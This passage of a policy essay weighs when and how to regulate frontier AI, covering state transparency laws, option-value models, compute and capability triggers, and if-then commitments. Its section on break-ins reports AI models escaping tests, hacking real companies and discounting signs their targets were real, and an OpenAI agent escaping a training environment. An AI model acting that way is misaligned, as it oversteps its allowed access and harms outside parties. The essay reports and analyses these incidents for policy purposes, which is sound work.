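They list 15 such policies. One is a government institute that studies AI risks and tests systems. Nine would require developers to register frontier models and document each model's purpose, its risks (as assessed by the company and by outsiders), plans to reduce those risks, monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures. Under two more, regulators could read these documents in full and the public could read redacted versions, and courts could compare one developer's documents with another's. The last three are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting.

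Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions on this list in February 2025. Their scores add up as follows:

| Jurisdiction | In force | Partly in force | Only proposed, in full or in part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
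| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States each scored a single point, for having a government AI institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents, and none fully required independent risk assessments. The EU's lead came partly from duties for general-purpose models that did not begin until August 2025.

They consider the objection that all this would burden developers too much. They reply that paperwork costs far less than limits on products, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most demanding parts. That is convincing for companies of that size, but it doesn't answer Dickinson and Frazier's worry that a government can order expensive documents and never learn whether they do any good.

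Another objection is that reporting duties lead to heavier regulation or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but say that disclosures have served their purpose if they persuade a democracy to go further. In their view, voters should not need protection from information about what they are using. This reply works as long as regulation expands because of the evidence. An agency can also grow because it has staff and a budget, and a sunset clause would be some protection against that.

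Their most original point is about lawsuits, which Dickinson and Frazier would mainly rely on. Lawyers routinely advise companies to be careful about writing down dangers, because a plaintiff may later show the document to a jury. Ford lost a case in 1981 partly because of what its own staff had written about risks. A company that faces liability but has no duty to document risks therefore has a reason not to look too closely for them. If the law requires a risk assessment, failing to write one is itself a violation.

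### What METR saw at Anthropic

Some evidence already exists, but the public cannot see it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

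Readers cannot easily judge which end of that range is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

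The missing evidence could have changed how people understood Anthropic's public risk report in August, which put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but a legislator who read only that statement would have thought there was more time than the private version suggested.

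Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing instructions for automating AI research could speed up a race to do it. That is a reason to keep the details from competitors, but a government could read them in confidence, as Casper and colleagues propose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all and urges Congress to subpoena the full evidence. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The praise is fair, because METR investigated with Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic could have avoided having to explain any redactions by refusing.

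### Three state transparency laws

The transparency laws that Anthropic backed in California, New York and Illinois oblige developers to disclose some of what they know.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect model weights. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.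 The law protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 has a modest review clause. Starting in January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but the legislature can ignore the recommendation.

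As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows the California law. But it shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers and report on them every year. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois went further in one respect. SB 315 requires independent third parties to audit frontier developers' safety practices every year, so companies are no longer the only judges of whether they keep their promises (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Dougherty (2026), in an article of the same title, reports that Pritzker wants Congress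 to pass something similar and blames special interests for its failure to do so.

The three laws have yielded little public evidence so far. New York's duties have not begun, and the Illinois law is too new for a yearly audit to have shown much. In California, developers have published their frameworks and model reports, so outsiders can check what developers do against what they promised. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework called for. Without SB 53, the California law, that framework would have been a voluntary promise. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

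Incident reports under SB 53 go to California in confidence, and the state's first public summary, with names removed, is due in January 2027. It may include few incidents, because the law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a model that deceives its own developer. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 would probably not have counted. SB 53 also doesn't list faster AI research among its catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply fully without telling California what METR learned at Anthropic.

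## How do irreversible harms and hard-to-repeal rules change the best time to act?

When people cannot undo a choice and expect to know more later, keeping the choice open has value. Economists call this option value, and it is the most precise argument for the evidence-bound approach. It can also support early rules, because the harm may be even harder to undo than the law.

### From wild land to AI bills

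*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) used this reasoning to argue for protecting nature. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version of Arrow and Fisher's model. In each of two periods, a planner can preserve a tract of land or develop it. Development is permanent, and the planner learns only at the start of the second period what each use is worth.

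Suppose that in period two developed land will be worth 10, while wild land will be worth either 0 or 16, with equal probability. Wild land is worth 8 on average, so a planner who compares only the averages would build at once. By waiting, the planner can build if wild land turns out to be worth 0 and preserve it if it turns out to be worth 16, for an average of 13. The option value is 13 minus 10, or 3, so the planner should wait unless building a period sooner brings in more than that.

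In general, the option value is E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]), where D and P are the period-two values of developed and preserved land, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. It is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before. This holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk.

Finance has a similar concept, the real option, which is a firm's right, but not obligation, to make an investment later. Fisher proved that the two are mathematically the same. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies the financial version to AI bills. He argues that regulators hold a "regulatory real option" and use up some of it when they pass a law, so a bill's benefits have to outweigh the lost flexibility as well as the ordinary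 costs. He adds that consumer protection, product recalls and discrimination law already apply to AI, along with more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents, so AI would still be subject to law while regulators wait.

Rinehart treats the law as the step that is hard to reverse. Arrow and Fisher saw development as that step, and their model strengthened the case for postponing it. Both views can be right. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, notes that environmental losses and the costs of a policy can each be irreversible. Publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model is much like bulldozing a forest, because neither is easy to undo. Rinehart does not discuss irreversible harm, except to say that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". That is true only if someone can still act after detecting the danger.

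*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, and research that lets developers reach the same ability with less computing. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model, so a government that waits may have to police far more places. The ratings are Barnett's judgments, and he concedes that the monitoring he proposes is less useful to a government that would be content with liability or reporting rules. Still, nobody can recall a published model, so its release is harder to undo than a bad statute, which legislators can amend, as the EU did in 2026.

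### A two-period example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off between the two kinds of irreversibility. Suppose AI has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous. If it is, it does harm worth 200 in each period without rules. A rule costs 6 per period, whether or not AI is dangerous. A rule written in period one prevents only half the harm, because legislators don't yet know what form the danger takes. At the start of period two everyone learns the truth, and legislators can then write a rule that fits the danger and prevents all the harm, also at a cost of 6.

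| Policy | Expected cost in period one | Expected cost in period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 | 20.6 |
| Early rule, permanent | 6 + 0.1 × 100 = 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Early rule, repealable | 6 + 0.1 × 100 = 16 | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 | 16.6 |

If a legislature waits and AI is dangerous, it suffers the full harm in period one and bears the cost of a rule only in period two. If AI is safe, it never bears that cost. An early rule cuts the expected harm from 20 to 10 but costs 6. If the rule is permanent, legislators can improve it in period two but not repeal it, so it costs another 6 even if AI turns out to be safe. (If they could not improve it either, period two would cost 16 and the total would be 32.) If they can repeal the rule, it costs the second 6 only when they need it.

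Being able to repeal the rule is worth 5.4 here, because it gives a 90% chance of saving 6. That is enough to make a repealable rule clearly better than waiting, whereas a permanent one is slightly worse, as Rinehart would expect. So legislators who worry about being stuck with a bad law can either wait or make the law easier to repeal, for instance with a sunset clause.

Even a repealable rule can be worse than waiting if it prevents too little harm. If the early rule prevents only a fifth of the harm, period one costs 6 + 0.1 × 160 = 22. The repealable version then costs 22.6 in total, compared with 20.6 for waiting. With these numbers, a repealable rule has to prevent at least 30% of the harm to be worth passing early, and a permanent one about 57%. The knowledge problem matters most here, because regulators who understand little about a danger may well write a rule that prevents less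 than 30% of the harm.

If the early rule prevents half the harm, the repealable version beats waiting when the probability of danger is above 6%, and the permanent version does when it is above about 11%. Two legislators who both estimate that probability at 8% could therefore disagree about an early bill only because one expects the law to be permanent.

The example so far assumes that the harm stops as soon as a fitted rule arrives. Suppose instead that any harm that gets through in period one repeats in period two whatever the government does, as it might if criminals already had copies of a dangerous open-weight model. Waiting then leads to a loss of 20 in each period, or 40 in total. With the repealable early rule, the loss in period one is still 16. In period two, the harm the rule failed to prevent returns, with an expected loss of 10, and keeping the rule in force against the remaining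 harm adds 0.6, for a total of 26.6 over both periods. The total under a permanent rule is 32, so a legislature that expected lasting harm should prefer even a permanent rule to none.

### When learning has a price

The example assumes that information arrives over time whatever the planner decides. Arrow and Fisher assumed the same about the value of land, and Hanemann (1985) calls this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. AI is different because developers hold much of the evidence and can keep it private.

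Suppose legislators learn the truth only if they pass a disclosure rule in period one, at a cost of 0.5. Waiting with disclosure costs 20.6 + 0.5 = 21.1. Without disclosure, period one still costs 20, but legislators enter period two knowing no more than before. Their best option is then to pass the half-effective rule, at an expected cost of 6 + 0.1 × 100 = 16, because doing nothing would cost 20. Waiting without disclosure therefore costs 20 + 16 = 36.

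Spending 0.5 on disclosure saves 14.9, whether the legislature waits or passes the repealable rule early. If it passes the rule early, disclosure cuts its costs from 32 to 17.1. A legislator who wants to wait therefore has as much reason to vote for a transparency law as one who wants to act now. Real disclosures will not settle the whole question, but even a 4% chance of learning the truth would justify spending the 0.5.

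Winter and Bullock (2026) base the strategy in *Radical Optionality* on this kind of reasoning. They agree with Rinehart that regulation is hard to change once it is in place, and they want to avoid restrictive rules for now. But they argue that a government needs years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. If it starts only when the danger is unmistakable, it won't have a suitable rule ready in time, and the harm might begin before it can respond, as with the idea of storing the swine flu vaccine. They would therefore spend almost unlimited public money on information and regulatory capacity, because they think even a small improvement in how society handles a change as big as the Industrial Revolution would be worth the cost.

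### What published economic models add

Economists have worked out richer versions of this problem, and their advice depends heavily on how they assume society learns.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can switch, sector by sector, to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have many harmful uses. They call that outcome a disaster. If it happens, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Society learns about the risk only as time passes, so each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In their numerical illustration, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one will occur, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower the probability to about 8%.

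They find that society should adopt such a technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, adoption takes almost 60 years. Society should adopt a better technology more slowly because a disaster would do more damage, while a short delay gives up little compared with the large gains still to come. Private firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with taxes that vary by sector, or it could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

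The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman say their conclusions need careful interpretation. Their most important assumption is that society learns equally fast whether or not it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where the chance of discovering a harm rises with the number of people using the technology.

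A simple example shows how learning by doing can justify faster adoption. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage of 5 in each. Ignoring discounting, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt it only if the probability of harm were below 20%. If full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful and the planner can then withdraw it, adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of 33%. Between 20% and 33%, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether to continue.

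Irreversibility weakens this result but does not always reverse it. Gans finds that when nobody can withdraw the technology, the chance to learn by doing makes an optimistic planner more cautious but may still lead a pessimistic one to try some early adoption. If the learning happens in a lab instead, gathering information is never a reason to adopt early.

Each assumption suits different harms. Schools probably cannot find out how AI changes students' motivation without letting students use it, and Gans argues that laboratory studies miss such indirect effects. Testers can measure whether an unreleased model finds security flaws, although the result may not show what attackers would achieve with it. Gans also has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument for early adoption is a poor guide to engineered pandemics, because society could not recover from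 one just by stopping its use of the technology.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both kinds of learning into one model. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad, and cannot scale it back. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes as new information arrives. A company that goes slower than the cap does no harm, because anything that worries a risk-taking company should worry society more. The speed limit is also the only such policy that the regulator would never later have a reason to abandon.

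The proof assumes that a regulator can measure scale and strictly enforce the cap. For AI, computing power is only a rough measure of scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be and who should set it. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems was premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

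Time can provide protection as well as information. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI progress by no more than a year. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In Gan's scenario, the danger from the final model is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. Even if a developer devoted all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with the permitted delay it can last at most 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take longer than that, and the regulator couldn't keep both promises.

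Under Gan's main policy, the developer concentrates on safety research first and then follows its original development path, later but with more computing power. At the lowest productivity at which both of the policy's promises hold, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which favors slowing development, so the results illustrate a mechanism and do not measure the actual risk. But they show that a pause is worth much less if researchers cannot use it productively, which the two-period example does not show.

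### What the example leaves out

The example caps the harm at 200 per period. If AI could cause human extinction, no cap is obviously right, and a large enough one will justify almost anything. With harm of 200,000, the repealable early rule would beat waiting even if it prevented only 0.03% of the harm. Winter and Bullock object that the benefits may be just as hard to bound, since AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, discusses the legal scholar John McGinnis's view that regulators should postpone rules on existential risk until they know more. The 1992 Rio Declaration conflicts with this view, since it says scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. But deciding whether a measure is cost-effective means comparing its cost with the harm it would prevent,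 which is difficult when that harm has no clear limit.

Foreign rivals can make a domestic rule less effective. If half the danger came from developers abroad, an early rule that halved the domestic harm would prevent only a quarter of the total, and waiting would be better. Rivals may also respond to what a country does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors, which could be companies or countries, whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends the gains for both. If each sees at once when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, they stop at a definite point. If each takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may continue until the disaster happens, and if trust is low enough, they always do. A country that restrains its own developers therefore needs a way to show its rivals that it has done so, and to check that they have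 done the same.

Harm may also arrive before the knowledge needed to prevent it. If everyone learned the truth one period later than in the example, waiting would cost 40.6 and the permanent early rule would cost 38, so the early rule would be better even though nobody could repeal it. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports the same pattern for climate policy. Waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and tipping points may come soon. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that where harm spreads exponentially, delay can cost orders of magnitude more than early intervention. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without a disaster can make society more confident that the technology is safe, but society can confirm that it is dangerous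 only when a disaster happens.

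## What evidence should trigger stronger rules?

If only a disaster can prove beyond doubt that AI is dangerous, a legislature has to decide in advance what weaker evidence is enough to justify stronger rules. It can write that trigger into law, and the trigger could be the amount of computing used to train a model, a test result, an incident or a forecast.

| Trigger | What it measures | Who can measure it | When it can fire | How a developer could game it |
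|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | The developer, or an auditor with its records | Before training, from the developer's plans | Reach the same ability with less computing, for example by training on a larger model's answers |
| Tested capability | What a model can do on set tasks | Anyone with full access to the model | During or after training | Test half-heartedly, or pick a lenient evaluator |
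| Observed incidents | Break-ins, thefts, injuries, near misses | Developers, victims and investigators | After something has gone wrong | Avoid looking, or define "incident" narrowly |
| Forecasts | Where capability or risk is heading | Anyone, though developers have the best data | Months or years ahead | Choose convenient assumptions |

Stricter rules should require stronger evidence, because a false alarm does more harm when the rule is strict. A forecast may justify hiring inspectors, and crossing a compute threshold may justify requiring tests. Blocking a product that millions of people want to use takes stronger evidence, such as a failed test.

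### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described the general form of such triggers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that ordinary users could not easily get that help.

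People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. A skeptic who thinks no model will cross a danger threshold for twenty years gives up very little by agreeing now to rules that apply only once one does. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use their safety frameworks to identify dangerous abilities in advance and explain how test results will affect decisions about releasing a model.

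Since 2024, companies have found if-then promises hard to keep, partly because it is often unclear whether the "if" has been met. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for biological and other weapons, though it had not confirmed this. Carrying out the "then" can also put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals make no similar promise. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped the promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would stop training if it could not make a model safe enough. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks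 the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports.

These changes weaken the case for relying on voluntary triggers. A company gives up the most by keeping a promise to delay when its model is far ahead or its rivals are close behind, which is also when the promise matters most. A statute would at least bind its domestic rivals too.

### Why compute thresholds are aging

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to define frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points to a clarification that Kaplan's comparison includes reinforcement learning,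 the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. California's law also counts the computing used in this stage.

SB 53 may still cover Anthropic, since a developer needs only one large model to fall under the law. But the law's requirement to publish a risk summary with each new frontier model would not apply to Anthropic's smaller models. Another commenter in the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, notes that "most" doesn't rule out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, used more than 10²⁶ operations. So the threshold may still cover the models that worry people most. Outsiders can't easily tell, because public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, according to Kaplan, so an auditor would need the developer's own records.

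The threshold is becoming outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and less than 10²⁵ after about 15 months. Lowering the American threshold (10²⁶) to the European one (10²⁵) would therefore give regulators little more than an extra year.

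backslashN sees a larger problem for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring every computing cluster big enough to train a dangerous model, because the necessary size keeps shrinking.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes a law that would cover only companies that meet a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do, but it will probably stay useful longer than compute, because the companies with the strongest models will tend to have large budgets even as training gets cheaper. The combined criteria would miss a small team that found a much cheaper way to train a strong model.

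Compute is still useful because a regulator can know how much a developer plans to use before the model exists. The regulator could require the developer to plan its security and testing before a large training run, even though the size of the run is a poor predictor of how dangerous the model will be.

### Tests that models outgrow

A capability threshold measures the danger more directly, but tests also become outdated. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was once a standard measure of AI models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A legal trigger set at 80% on this exam would have covered GPT-4 and almost every leading model since, while one set at 95% would never have covered any model.

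A simulation of the actual threat is more informative than an exam. The Frontier Model Forum describes a trial in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack with and without access to a model. Such a trial takes longer, so the model may be outdated by the time the results are ready.

Developers often justify a release by showing that a model is too weak to do serious harm. This argument requires tests that the model fails, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few are left. When a model passes every test, testers learn only that it can do at least what the hardest one requires. The post suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved. These would help track progress in mathematics, but they would reveal little about whether a model could help a terrorist.

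A trigger based on tests needs a rule for unclear results. The stronger rules will apply to a model with unclear results if the developer must show that it is below the threshold, as they did under Anthropic's policy for Claude Opus 4, but not if the regulator must show that it is above. Unclear results will become more common as developers run out of useful tests, and the burden of proof may then matter more than the threshold.

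Test results also depend on the tester's effort. A tester who gives a model poor tools or too few attempts will underestimate it, and a developer may prefer such a tester. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on the rigor of their reasoning and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign the best ones to developers.

### The evidence from Mythos Preview

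Amodei writes that evidence of AI's power and risks has become "undeniable", and his main example is what Claude Mythos Preview can do. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their software.

The two main steps in attacking a program are finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner doesn't want. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test with flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

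*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The gain in exploitation is more worrying because attackers need an exploit, while defenders can often repair a flaw without writing one.

Seven months is a long time in AI, but Congress seldom passes a major law that fast. Someone who extended the trend would have expected this ability by about November 2026, so a legislator who trusted the trend had nearly as much reason to start work before Mythos as after it. The model's main political effect was probably to convince people who had not trusted the trend.

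Mythos is also direct evidence for only one of the four dangers Amodei wants compulsory tests for. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy may not be far behind, but these are forecasts. A strict supporter of the evidence-bound approach could accept binding rules on hacking and still ask for more evidence on biological weapons. The best reply is that Mythos made the forecasts more credible, since people had predicted dangerous hacking ability before anyone could demonstrate it. But one correct prediction does not show how reliable such predictions are.

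### Break-ins during tests

Mythos showed what a model could do under controlled conditions. In the following months, models from several companies entered real systems they were not supposed to touch. OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents involving Claude models between July 30 and September 9. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

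Anthropic examined its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

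These incidents are strong evidence of bad containment, since several of the best-funded developers let models reach outside systems during tests. They are weaker evidence that models will seek out victims on their own, because in Anthropic's cases people had given the models a hacking task and told them the targets were not real. Still, a careful human tester who saw signs that a target was real would have stopped.

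An incident can also show that a planned rule would not address the problem. Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model's release, but these models did their damage during testing, some of it presumably before release. Compulsory testing could even make such accidents more common by increasing the number of tests. A rule that fits this evidence would set standards for isolating models during testing.

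The break-ins exposed gaps in incident reporting too. SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI case, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told a local newspaper that this was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. Anthropic's framework, published weeks before the company disclosed its first case, has a similar gap. Its definition of a critical incident covers stolen or tampered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape oversight. A break-in with little damage and no deception would probably not qualify.

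In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer and colleagues (2026) urge California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In November Newsom's office published next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

Even with a wider definition, basing how strictly the state regulates each company on its own incident count would discourage monitoring. A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so the careful companies would face the strictest rules. It would be better for a serious incident at one company to trigger a review of the rules for all of them.

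### A forecast that worked as a trigger

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The threshold applies if the acceleration is either observed or expected. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing, the company said its conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

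Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate was uncertain enough for people to argue over it for months. By counting expectations as evidence, Anthropic didn't have to settle that argument first. This helps when AI research is speeding up, because the acceleration can continue while people wait to confirm it.

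But Anthropic set the threshold, made the forecast and decided that it had crossed the threshold. A regulator who suspected another company of forecasting too little progress would have trouble proving it. Anthropic also had unusual reasons to be open. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, and some investors may welcome news that research is accelerating. If crossing the threshold had meant stopping work, the company would have had a strong reason to forecast slower progress.

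Independent forecasters have less to gain, but they have worse data and their methods can fail. The simplest method is to extend a trend, which Epoch AI calls a "naive" forecast. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many tests into one score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Extending the old trend in April 2024 would have predicted only a little over half of the gain that followed.

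An uncertain forecast can still be useful. In the two-period example, a rule that legislators could later repeal was worth adopting when the probability of danger was just above 6%. A law could therefore trigger stronger rules when forecasters see a substantial chance of crossing a threshold, even if they don't think it likely. It would also have to specify who the forecasters are, since that choice could determine whether the stronger rules take effect.

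### Should developers agree on limits?

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer could pass each limit only after showing it had enough safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. This would be an if-then commitment for the whole industry. OpenAI argues that companies must share it, because a cautious company acting alone would lose ground to its rivals. When one of its agents escaped from a training environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost".

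OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, across huge amounts of text. If it assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ to the actual next tokens in a test text, its loss, also called log-perplexity, is −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n. Its perplexity is e raised to the loss. Better predictions lower both.

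In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this simple process. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he put GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises from about 37% at 0.99 to about 47% at 0.76. That change looks small for such a large difference in ability, so a limit based on log-perplexity would have to be very precise.

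Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects better pretraining methods as well as bigger training runs. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it much better than compute alone for setting the pace, but was unsure that it was exactly the right measure. Loss also can't saturate as quickly as a multiple-choice exam.

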